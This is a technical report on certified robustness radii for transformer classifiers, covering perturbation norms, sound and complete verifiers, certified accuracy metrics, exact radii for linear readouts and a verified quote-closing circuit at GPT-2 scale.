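# Certified robustness radii for transformer classifiers, and how verifiers rule out a change of decision

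## Transformers, their decisions and the size of a perturbation

A robustness radius measures how far the numbers that enter a neural network, or the numbers inside it, can move in any direction before the network's decision changes. Interest in these radii grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. This report covers transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models and many image classifiers.

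A sentiment classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative takes in a list of vectors, one for each word. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for proving that a transformer's label will not change when one word's vector moves by up to a given distance. The researchers tested it on small transformers trained on Yelp reviews. For a one-layer model, the proven distance averaged 0.483 over the word positions in ten test reviews. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement, and the nearest word that flipped the label was 1.005 away on average. The smallest change that flips the label therefore lies between those two distances on average, but the results don't show where.

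### From a sentence to a decision

A tokenizer splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table then maps each token to a vector called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, each embedding has 768 numbers.

The embedding is the opening value of a running total. Every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The vector that builds up in this way at each position is the residual stream, a view of the architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out in detail. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, writes one block of GPT-2 compactly. The vector $x_j$ at position $j$ becomes first $x'_j$ and then $x''_j$:

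$$x'_j = x_j + \sum_{h=1}^{H} y_j^{(h)}, \qquad x''_j = x'_j + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'_j)).$$

Here $y_j^{(h)}$ is the output of attention head $h$, LN is a normalization step and MLP is the feed-forward layer. GPT-2 small stacks 12 such blocks with 12 heads in each.

Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a steady scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ to each coordinate:

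$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}}} + b,$$

with a small constant $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$ that prevents division by zero. The divisor depends on the input, so the step is not linear. Models differ in where they place it, and some researchers simplify or remove it to make proofs easier.

Attention is the only step in which positions exchange information. Write $z_j$ for the normalized vector at position $j$. Each head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j = W_Q^\top z_j$, a key $k_j = W_K^\top z_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V^\top z_j$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$ (64 in GPT-2 small). The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head adds up the values with those weights:

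$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O^\top \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

In a language model that generates text from left to right, $j$ runs only over positions up to $i$, while in most sentiment classifiers it runs over the whole sentence.

Attention is hard for verifiers to handle partly because changing one word's score changes the weights on all the words. With scores 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Raising the second score to 1 changes them to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, then weights by values. If a perturbation changes both factors, their product can't be a linear function of the perturbation.

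The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and another linear map.

After the last block comes the readout. A language model takes the final vector at the last position. The sentiment classifiers that Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, test, which include a compressed version of the language model BERT, pool the vectors of all positions. If $r$ is the resulting vector, after any final normalization, then a linear readout gives class or token $t$ the score

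$$\ell_t = u_t^\top r + b_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a learned vector and $b_t$ a learned number. This raw score is the logit. The decision is the argmax, meaning the class with the highest logit. A softmax over the logits would produce probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the decision doesn't need it.

The margin between the chosen class $y$ and a competitor $t$ is the difference between their logits, $m_{y,t} = \ell_y - \ell_t$. A review with logit 2.1 for "positive" and −0.4 for "negative" has a margin of 2.5. The decision stands while every margin is positive and flips if a perturbation pushes any margin below zero. Much of the verification literature works with inputs that the model classifies correctly, so an unchanged decision is also a correct one. On a misclassified input, a radius would guarantee that perturbations within it leave the wrong decision unchanged.

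### What counts as a classifier

The sentiment model and a vision transformer both have a classification head, a readout with one logit per class. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches, maps each patch to a vector and then proceeds as above. Its input is an image, so a perturbation is a change of pixel values.

Safety filters often have a single score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes, small classifiers that take a language model's hidden vectors as input, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The simplest kind takes the dot product of one learned vector with the hidden vector at each position and averages the results. A sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1, and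 the filter flags the request if that number exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The sigmoid always increases, so the test $\sigma(s) > \tau$ is the same as

$$s > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

A verifier can therefore drop the sigmoid and check whether the score is above or below a fixed number. This also works for filters with two logits, because a softmax over two logits is a sigmoid of their difference. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a filter that computes the probability of "unsafe" at every token of a model's answer. Its thresholds of 0.975 and 0.70 correspond to logit differences of about 3.66 and 0.85.

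The decision being certified may also involve more than one score. Their filter stops an answer when one token reaches the upper threshold or when two tokens in a row reach the lower one. A proof that an answer still passes after a perturbation would have to rule out both events at every position. Other filters have more than two classes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that classifies each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

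A language model becomes a classifier once someone specifies the candidate next tokens. One task in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) is to close a quotation, and the only candidates are the single and double quotation marks. The decision is whichever mark has the higher logit. A proof that the decision is robust therefore covers only the choice between these two marks. A perturbation could raise a third token's logit above both, and this would not count as a change of decision.

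### Measuring a perturbation

To state how far a vector has moved, one needs a norm, a rule that assigns a length to the change $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d)$. Three norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any coordinate. All changes with norm at most $\epsilon$ form a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The perturbation set, which is the set of changes that a certificate covers, is usually a ball of this kind.

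Whether a perturbation of a given size can change the decision may depend on the norm. For example, suppose a linear score on vectors with two coordinates equals 6 at the starting point and has weights $w = (3, 4)$, so that a move $\delta$ changes the score by $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. The decision is "positive" as long as the score is above zero. The move within radius 1 that lowers the score most is different for each norm.

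| Ball of radius 1 | Shape | Worst move | Largest fall | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | diamond | (0, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | disc | (−0.6, −0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | square | (−1, −1) | 7 | −1 |

In the diamond, an adversary does best by putting the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the larger weight. The square lets both coordinates move by the full amount at once, which is enough to flip the decision.

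The falls of 4, 5 and 7 are themselves norms of $w$: its largest entry, its straight-line length and the sum of its entries. In general, for a ball in the ℓp norm,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} w^\top \delta = \epsilon \, \|w\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The formula also applies to margins at a linear readout, because a margin is a linear score with weights $u_y - u_t$. Somani uses it to show that if every coordinate of the vector entering the readout can move by up to $\epsilon$, the margin can fall by at most $\epsilon \|u_y - u_t\|_1$, and some perturbation reduces it by exactly that amount.

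A sentence has many vectors, and each perturbed word usually gets its own ball. For a linear score, the worst-case change is then the sum of one dual-norm term per perturbed word. A transformer's margin is not linear in the embeddings, but the method of Shi and colleagues bounds it from below with a linear function and applies the dual-norm formula to that function.

Distances in different norms are not comparable. If each of 768 coordinates changes by 0.01, the change has length 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.68 in ℓ1. The Yelp figures also vary by norm. For the one-layer model, Shi and colleagues proved average distances of 0.483 in ℓ2, 1.809 in ℓ1 and 0.043 in ℓ∞. The nearest replacement words that flipped the label were 13.917 away in ℓ1 and 0.155 away in ℓ∞. The proved distance is about half the distance to a known flip in ℓ2 but only an eighth of it in ℓ1. Some of that gap may come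 from looseness in the proof, and some may be real, since a ball contains many vectors that belong to no word and these may flip the label at a shorter distance.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The search through the vocabulary was an attack, an attempt to find a flip. More common attacks use gradients. They start at a point in the perturbation set, compute which direction lowers the margin fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat, staying inside the set. If the attack reaches a point with a different decision, the set contains a flip, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on that point. If it doesn't, it shows only that the points it visited are not flips. The set contains far more points than any search can visit, and gradients may lead away from the flips.

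Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, demonstrated this by training small networks with flips planted in known places. One part of the training pushed each planted point just over the decision boundary into the wrong class, while the other trained the network to withstand attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 gradient steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attack methods. Both attacks missed 206 planted flips across 26 networks, including all 20 in the two vision transformers.

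Their measurements suggest why. In one of those vision transformers, the input has 75 coordinates, each of which can change by up to 0.2, and the planted flips lay on average 0.00073 from the nearest point with the original decision. A cube extending that distance in every direction would fill less than one part in $10^{180}$ of the perturbation set, though the actual regions where the decision flips may stretch further in some directions. These networks are artificial, and one trained in the normal way may have no such regions, but a failed attack is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

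A proof has to cover every point in the perturbation set at once, so it uses ranges of values. *Veriphi* (2026) combines attacks and proofs in a typical way. The program attacks first, because attacks take little compute, and reports any perturbation it finds that changes the decision. If it finds none, it runs a verifier, which computes a lower and an upper bound on each logit over the whole set. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, no perturbation in the set changes the decision.

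That test can fail to certify a robust model. Suppose one logit ranges from 1 to 3 and its competitor from 0 to 2, but they rise and fall together, so the margin is always 1. The ranges overlap, so the test is inconclusive. A positive lower bound on the margin would prove that the decision cannot change, which is one reason verifiers often work with margins directly. A verification run can end with a proof of robustness, a perturbation that changes the decision, or neither.

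The rules of the field's annual competition reflect the difference between proofs and counterexamples. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a correct proof and a correct counterexample each earn 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that the organizers can run. They can check that input in one pass through the network, whereas checking the opposite claim would mean verifying the whole perturbation set again.

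## The true radius, the certified radius and what "exact" means

Verifiers entered in competitions check one perturbation set of a fixed size at a time. Stating a radius requires finding how large that set can grow before it contains an input that changes the classifier's decision.

### The distance to the nearest flip

Write $f(x)$ for the decision at a point $x$, and fix a norm. The true radius at $x_0$ is the distance to the nearest point with a different decision:

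$$r^*(x_0) = \inf\{\, \|\delta\| : f(x_0 + \delta) \neq f(x_0) \,\}.$$

Here inf stands for infimum, the largest number that does not exceed the size of any flip. The definition uses an infimum instead of a minimum because there may be no nearest flip. For example, the linear score used earlier to compare norms starts at 6 and falls by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so it first reaches zero at distance 1.2. If a score of exactly zero counts as positive, there are flips at distances arbitrarily close to 1.2, but none at 1.2 itself. The infimum is still 1.2, as it is when zero counts as negative and the nearest flip lies at exactly that distance. A classifier that gives the same decision everywhere has no flips, and its true radius is infinite by convention.

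Ties therefore matter only at the edge of the ball. The open ball, which holds the changes with norm strictly below $r^*$, never contains a flip, but the closed ball also holds the changes with norm exactly $r^*$, and one of those may be a flip. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a point counts as $\epsilon$-robust only if its radius is strictly greater than $\epsilon$, which makes the closed ball of radius $\epsilon$ safe. Liu and colleagues require every margin to stay above zero throughout a closed ball, and Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, class a worst-case margin of exactly zero as not robust. The margin is continuous, so if it is positive on the whole closed ball, it is also positive slightly beyond it.

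Some published guarantees lack that slack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, states its main theorem for the closed ball. For a classifier with scores $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, the theorem gives a radius of 1 at the point $x = 1$. But a move of exactly 1 can reach $x = 0$, where the scores tie and the decision depends on the tie-breaking rule. The theorem is therefore safer to read as a guarantee for the open ball.

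Some researchers measure the distance to a wrong answer instead of a changed one. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance to the nearest point where the decision differs from the true label. An input that the model already gets wrong then has radius zero, however stable the wrong decision is.

### Bounds from proofs and bounds from attacks

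A certified radius is a number that someone has proved to be no larger than $r^*$. Attacks give a bound from the other side, because every flip is at least $r^*$ away:

$$r_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; r^* \;\le\; r_{\text{flip}}.$$

Suppose a verifier certifies a review at 0.05, meaning that no smaller change alters the decision, and an attack finds a change of size 0.08 that does. Most other changes of size 0.08 may be harmless. Changes of size 0.06 may all leave the decision intact, or the attack may have missed one that alters it. The true radius is therefore between 0.05 and 0.08, so the certified radius is at least 62.5% of it (0.05/0.08). A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof could raise the lower bound. If the two bounds met, the certified radius would be exact.

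For transformers, the true and certified radii can be far apart. In the Yelp experiments of Shi and colleagues, the average certified ℓ2 radius fell from 0.483 for a one-layer model to 0.072 for a three-layer model. The distance to the nearest word that flipped the label, which is an upper bound on the true radius, changed little, from 1.005 to 1.090. The certified radius fell from 48% of the upper bound to 7%. This could be because the deeper model has label-changing perturbations closer to the input, or because the proof is looser.

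Later work suggests that looseness explains at least part of it. Liu and colleagues used tighter bounds for the products inside attention and compared their method with that of Shi and colleagues on the same models. With one layer, the certified radii were similar. With six layers, the new radius was up to 3.6 times the old one, and where it was 3.6 times as large, the older method had certified at most 28% of the true radius. A certified radius therefore depends on the verifier as well as the model, and comparing two models with a loose verifier may mostly show which is easier to analyze.

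### Soundness, completeness and "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a perturbation set that contains a perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always returned "unknown" would meet it. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or returns a counterexample.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation. For ordinary ReLU networks, Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. In *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, the practical limit for networks without special training was about 10,000 neurons and six layers. Most methods for transformers are incomplete and instead compute a bound on the worst case.

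An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its bound is too loose to show whether the set contains a flip. There may be no flip, or there may be one that the verifier's search missed. Papers use conflicting names for the case with no flip. Liu and colleagues call it a false alarm because the bound indicates a violation that does not exist, while Maleki and Adibi call it a false negative because a robust input fails the test.

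Complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they reach their time limit. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition, on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided.

Proving that a method is sound is easier than ensuring that a program is. Eight of the thirteen programs in the competition's regular track returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Rounding is one way a program can depart from the mathematics of its method.

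### From a yes-or-no check to a radius

A verifier takes a size $\epsilon$ as input, so finding a radius takes repeated checks. Balls of different sizes are nested, so if one contains no flip, no smaller ball does, and if one contains a flip, every larger ball does too. Bisection can therefore test the midpoint of an interval and raise the lower end to the midpoint if the verifier proves there is no flip, or lower the upper end to it if the verifier finds one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses this kind of search in its experiments to choose perturbation sizes for image classifiers, between 0 and 16/255 in ℓ∞.

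With a complete verifier and enough time, the lower end of the search interval is always a certified radius, and the upper end is the radius of a ball that contains an input that flips the decision. Each check halves the interval, so ten checks shrink it from 0.16 to about 0.00016. The true radius lies inside the interval, but the reported number is still a lower bound, though very close to the true radius.

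"Unknown" breaks the symmetry. The usual search, which Liu and colleagues also run, lowers the upper end after every failed check, whether or not the verifier has found a flip. Starting from the interval between 0 and 0.16, the example above might have come about like this:

| Size tested | Result | Certified so far | Upper end of search | Smallest known flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | flip found | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
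| 0.04 | proof | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.06 | unknown | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | proof | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

After four checks, the search has narrowed to between 0.05 and 0.06, but the true radius could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.08. The verifier failed to prove robustness at 0.06, and the only known flip is still at 0.08. More checks would converge on the largest radius this verifier can prove, which may be well below the true radius.

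The search can even miss that size. If a verifier relies on a numerical optimizer or a time limit, it may fail at 0.06 but succeed at 0.065, a size the search will never try. The certified radius of 0.05 is still valid, because it depends only on checks that ended in a proof.

### Exact for which function and which changes

The true radius depends on the function, the norm and the set of changes under consideration, so a claim that a radius is exact means little unless all three are specified. For example, the linear score of 6 has an exact radius of 1.5 in ℓ1, 1.2 in ℓ2 and about 0.86 in ℓ∞. Allowing a second word to change can only shrink the radius or leave it the same, because the larger set still includes every change to the first word alone.

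The same number can be an exact radius for one set of changes and only an upper bound for another. In the Yelp experiments of Shi and colleagues, the distance to the nearest word that changes the decision is the exact radius for replacing one word with another, but only an upper bound when any point in the ball around the original word is allowed.

The ball around a hidden vector can contain vectors that no input produces. Suppose the linear score reads a hidden vector with two coordinates, with weights 3 and 4, and the earlier layers can change only the first coordinate, for any text. The exact ℓ2 radius for the ball is still 1.2, but a flip at that distance requires changing the second coordinate. Along the first coordinate alone, the score falls by 3 per unit, so the nearest change of decision that an input could cause is at distance 2. The radius of 1.2 is still a valid lower bound on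 that distance, because removing vectors from the perturbation set can't bring a flip closer.

Massena and colleagues encounter this problem in networks that label every pixel of an image. They translate a ball of input changes into a larger ball of score changes and look for the worst point in it. They call the resulting bound pessimistic because some of those score changes cannot arise from any allowed input.

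A text benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, has this gap and another. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, but verifiers receive only a small two-layer network that classifies these vectors, so the language model is not part of the function under test. Ladner and colleagues report that the perturbation set is the smallest box around the vectors of several altered versions of a sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but it does not cover a rewording whose vector falls outside.

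Interpretability researchers sometimes isolate a circuit, a small group of attention heads and neurons that reproduces a model's behavior on one task. A circuit may be small enough for an exact solver. For example, a circuit whose margin is 2 at the starting point and falls by 4 per unit in the worst direction has an exact radius of 0.5. The full model's margin is the circuit's margin plus a remainder from everything the researchers left out. If the remainder is zero at the starting point but falls by 6 per unit in that direction, the full model changes its decision at a distance of 0.2. If the remainder rises wherever the circuit's margin falls, the full model's radius may be larger than 0.5. Unlike the radius for the ball of hidden vectors, the circuit's radius can be either too large or too small.

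A result about the circuit applies to the full model only with a proof that bounds the remainder's effect. Within distance 0.1, the circuit's margin stays at 1.6 or more. If the remainder provably lowers the margin by less than 1.6 everywhere in that ball, the full model is certified at 0.1. Agreement between the circuit and the model on a set of test sentences doesn't provide such a bound because, like a failed attack, it leaves other points in the ball unchecked.

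**A classifier averaged over noise.** Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that returns the class a model picks most often when random noise is added to its input. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, by which the certified ℓ2 radius is about 2.3 if the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and 99% of the noisy copies get the same class. That radius holds for the majority vote. The original model decides differently on the other 1% of the copies, some of which may lie much closer to the input than 2.3, and it can even disagree with the vote at the input itself.

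### Certified accuracy and the average radius

Each input has its own radius, but most papers report one figure for a whole test set. Certified accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change of size up to $\epsilon$ alters the decision. At $\epsilon = 0$, it equals ordinary accuracy.

Certified accuracy at a given perturbation size is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are classified correctly and truly robust at that size. The share still classified correctly under an attack is an upper bound. An input needs only one sound proof, so results from different verifiers can be pooled. In one example from Maleki and Adibi, on images of handwritten digits, a fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs, and a slower, tighter one certified only 22% on its own, partly because it often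 failed to finish. Running the fast one first and the slow one on the rest certified 36%. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, which left 12% of the inputs unresolved.

Undecided cases count as failures in certified accuracy, and they can obscure which of two models is more robust. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for two image classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The last column shows the highest possible robust accuracy, which is the certified share plus the undecided share.

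| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust.

A verifier's success rate on a competition benchmark also differs from its certified accuracy. For the benchmark's two small vision transformers, the proposers discarded images that an attack could get misclassified and images that a simple verifier could certify, then kept 100 for each model. Proving robustness for half of these images would therefore not show a certified accuracy of 50%.

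The average certified radius compresses the test set differently. If misclassified inputs count as zero, it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy $A(\epsilon)$:

$$\text{average radius} = \int_0^\infty A(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon.$$

Classifiers with very different curves of certified accuracy against radius can have the same average radius. Sun and colleagues compare two noise-averaged classifiers on a test set split evenly between two classes. One always returns the same class, so it is right on half the inputs and no perturbation changes its decision. The other is right on every input, with 90% of each input's noisy copies assigned to the correct class. With 100 noisy copies per input, their average radii are 0.750 and 0.756. At a radius of 0.5, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% and the other about 100%, but at a radius of 1 the constant classifier still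 has 50% and the other has 0%.

The ranking by average radius also depends on the amount of computation. The constant classifier is ahead with 50 noisy copies, behind with 100 and ahead again with 200, because the provable radius for an input on which all copies agree grows with the number of copies. Sun and colleagues found the same bias in practice. On a standard set of small images, training methods that raised the average radius did so by increasing it on inputs that were already easy, and they did worse than plain training with noise on hard inputs.

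Averages in the transformer literature often leave out misclassified inputs. Shi and colleagues' average certified radius of 0.483 covers ten reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly, so it can't be compared with an average that counts each misclassified input as zero.

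## Exact radii for linear readouts

A verifier for a whole transformer usually finds only a lower bound on the true radius. If the perturbation is applied to the last vector before the logits and the readout is linear, a short formula gives the true radius. The same formula works for a linear monitor attached to any layer.

### Margin divided by dual norm

Let $r$ be the vector that enters the readout, $y$ the chosen class and $\eta$ a change to $r$. Each logit is $u_t^\top r + b_t$, so after the change the margin over a competitor $t$ is

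$$m_{y,t}(r + \eta) = m_{y,t}(r) + (u_y - u_t)^\top \eta.$$

Write $w_t$ for the difference vector $u_y - u_t$ and $\|\cdot\|_*$ for the dual norm. In a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the last term can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon\|w_t\|_*$, so the margin stays positive as long as $\epsilon$ is below $m_{y,t}(r)/\|w_t\|_*$. No change smaller than

$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{m_{y,t}(r)}{\|u_y - u_t\|_*}$$

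can therefore flip the decision. A competitor with the same readout vector as $y$ and a lower logit can never catch up, and its ratio counts as infinite.

So far $\rho$ is only a certified radius. Showing that it is exact requires flips at distances arbitrarily close to $\rho$. Let $t$ be the competitor with the smallest ratio. The worst move of size $\rho$ against its difference vector $w_t$ lowers the margin by exactly $\rho\|w_t\|_*$, which is the whole margin. In ℓ∞, for example, this move changes every coordinate by $\rho$, with the sign opposite to that of $w_t$. The two classes are now tied, and any slightly longer move in the same direction puts $t$ ahead of $y$. A third class may be ahead of both by then, but the decision has still changed.

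*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this construction and explains it geometrically. The points where a linear classifier chooses $y$ form a polyhedron, and on each face $y$ ties with one competitor. The smallest change that flips the decision follows the shortest path to the nearest face. Their program lengthens this path by 2% to get past the tie.

The radius is still exact when linear steps precede the readout, because together they form a single linear function. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compress an image $x$ to a shorter vector $Wx$ and analyze a linear classifier that reads it. Its score is $u^\top W x + b$, so the weights on the pixels are $W^\top u$, and the radius in pixel space is the margin divided by the dual norm of $W^\top u$. They call these radii exact,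 but prove only that smaller perturbations can't change the decision. The construction above shows that a perturbation of this size reaches a tie, provided that the pixels can move freely. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the nearest tie may lie outside that range, and the true radius may be larger.

For a nonlinear classifier, versions of this formula give lower and upper bounds on the radius instead of its exact value. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) divides the margin by the largest dual norm of its gradient within a surrounding ball. This gives a lower bound, valid up to the radius of that ball. For a linear classifier, the gradient is $w_t$ everywhere, so the bound equals the true radius. For a nonlinear one, the gradient may be largest far from the path to the nearest decision change, so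 the bound can be smaller than the true radius. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest face of the resulting polyhedron, and repeats until the decision changes. The size of the total change to the input is an upper bound on the true radius, because that change is enough to flip the decision.

### The runner-up may not be the nearest competitor

Suppose the chosen class has two competitors, A and B, and the readout takes a vector with three coordinates.

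| Competitor | Margin | Difference vector | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (1, −2, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.306 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.2 | (4, −3, 1) | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.15 |

For ℓ∞, the dual norm is 3.5 for A and 8 for B, which gives radii of 0.7/3.5 = 0.20 and 1.2/8 = 0.15. The exact ℓ∞ radius of the decision is the smaller of these, 0.15, which comes from B even though A has the higher score.

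The perturbation that reaches the tie is (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15). It lowers the margin over B by 0.6 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 1.2, to zero. The margin over A falls by only 0.525, to 0.175, so A, the runner-up, is still behind the predicted class when B ties with it.

In ℓ2, the difference vectors have lengths of about 2.291 and 5.099, and B is again the nearer competitor, at a distance of 0.235. The smallest change that produces a tie is now about (−0.185, 0.138, −0.046), which is largest in the first coordinate because B's difference vector is largest there.

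Softmax probabilities depend only on the logits, and here they are about 56% for the chosen class, 28% for A and 17% for B. The radius also depends on how fast each margin can fall, so these probabilities alone don't determine it. Two tokens with nearly identical readout vectors have a short difference vector, so reversing their order may take a large perturbation even if their logits are close.

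### Two candidates or the whole vocabulary

A third competitor, C, has margin 1.3 and difference vector (5, 0, 0). Only one entry is nonzero, so all three dual norms equal 5 and C's radius is 0.26 in every norm. Adding C doesn't change the decision's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii, because B is still nearer in those norms. The ℓ1 radius drops from 0.30 to 0.26, even though C has the lowest score.

Adding a competitor can lower the minimum but never raise it. A radius computed for two candidate tokens is therefore an upper bound on the radius over the whole vocabulary, assuming the same token wins in both cases, so it does not by itself certify the decision over the whole vocabulary. If a token outside the pair has the highest logit, the radius for the pair doesn't apply to the model's next-token decision.

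Checking every token takes little compute. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates, so the formula needs roughly 40 million subtractions and as many additions for each prompt.

For some perturbations, it is enough to check only the runner-up. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines how a language model's chosen tokens change with numerical precision. The top token changes exactly when the perturbation raises some competitor's logit, relative to the top one, by more than the original gap between them. The paper's practical test uses only the gap between the top two tokens, on the simplifying assumption that the disturbance spreads about evenly over the logits. A typical logit moves by about 0.026, while the third token's logit is usually well over 0.1 below the second's, so the third token rarely affects the outcome.

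Within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the vector entering the readout, the largest possible fall in the margin over token $t$ is $\epsilon\|w_t\|_*$, where $w_t$ is the difference vector for that token. This amount varies by token, so the runner-up does not always have the nearest decision boundary. A token far down the ranking may have a nearer one if its difference vector is long enough.

### A quote-closing circuit at GPT-2 scale

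Somani applies the formula to a circuit that closes quotations in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The robustness property covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half of which require a single quotation mark and half a double one. For each prompt, every coordinate of the final residual stream vector may change by up to $\epsilon$, and the circuit must still score the same mark higher. There is only one competing mark, so the ℓ∞ radius is the margin divided by $\|u_y - u_t\|_1$.

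The circuit has three edges. The embedding feeds the first feed-forward layer, this layer feeds one attention head, and the head feeds the logits. Somani first looked for such a circuit inside the trained model, but the best sparse candidate, with 17 edges, made a mistake on one of 512 new prompts. The successful version came from changing the model:

1. Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative that can give weights of exactly zero, and removed layer normalization, which made the readout linear.
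2. A short program took over the head's choice of positions. It selects them by a fixed rule based on the tokens and their order, in place of the products of queries and keys.
3. Further training adjusted only the head's value and output matrices. All other parameters stayed frozen, and Somani compared cryptographic hashes to confirm it.

The proof then goes through the prompts one by one. Fixing the prompt also fixes the program's selection. The feed-forward layer uses LeakyReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. The verifier computes each input to LeakyReLU as an exact fraction, and the sign determines which case applies. The perturbation $\eta$ enters after the feed-forward layer and the attention head, so it can't change any of those signs or the program's selection. Everything before the readout therefore reduces to a vector of exact fractions,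 and the logits become linear functions of $\eta$.

Each prompt then requires only one comparison, between the margin and $\epsilon\|u_y - u_t\|_1$. All 1,280 prompts passed at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The exact radii run from 0.01515 to 0.03640, with a median of 0.02261.

The whole run took 66.61 seconds, including the proofs of three other properties: that the circuit agrees with a simple reference program, that each edge is necessary for some prompts, and that irrelevant changes to the text don't alter the decision. The run required no solver search. An earlier version of the verifier left the intermediate quantities as unknowns for a solver and took about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt, so the full list would have taken about a week. The two versions agreed on the eight prompts that Somani used to compare them.

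The two tokens are the same for every prompt, so the denominator $\|u_y - u_t\|_1$ is constant. Ranking the prompts by radius therefore gives the same order as ranking them by margin, and the largest margin is 2.4 times the smallest. With more candidates, the two rankings would match only if the same competitor were nearest for every prompt.

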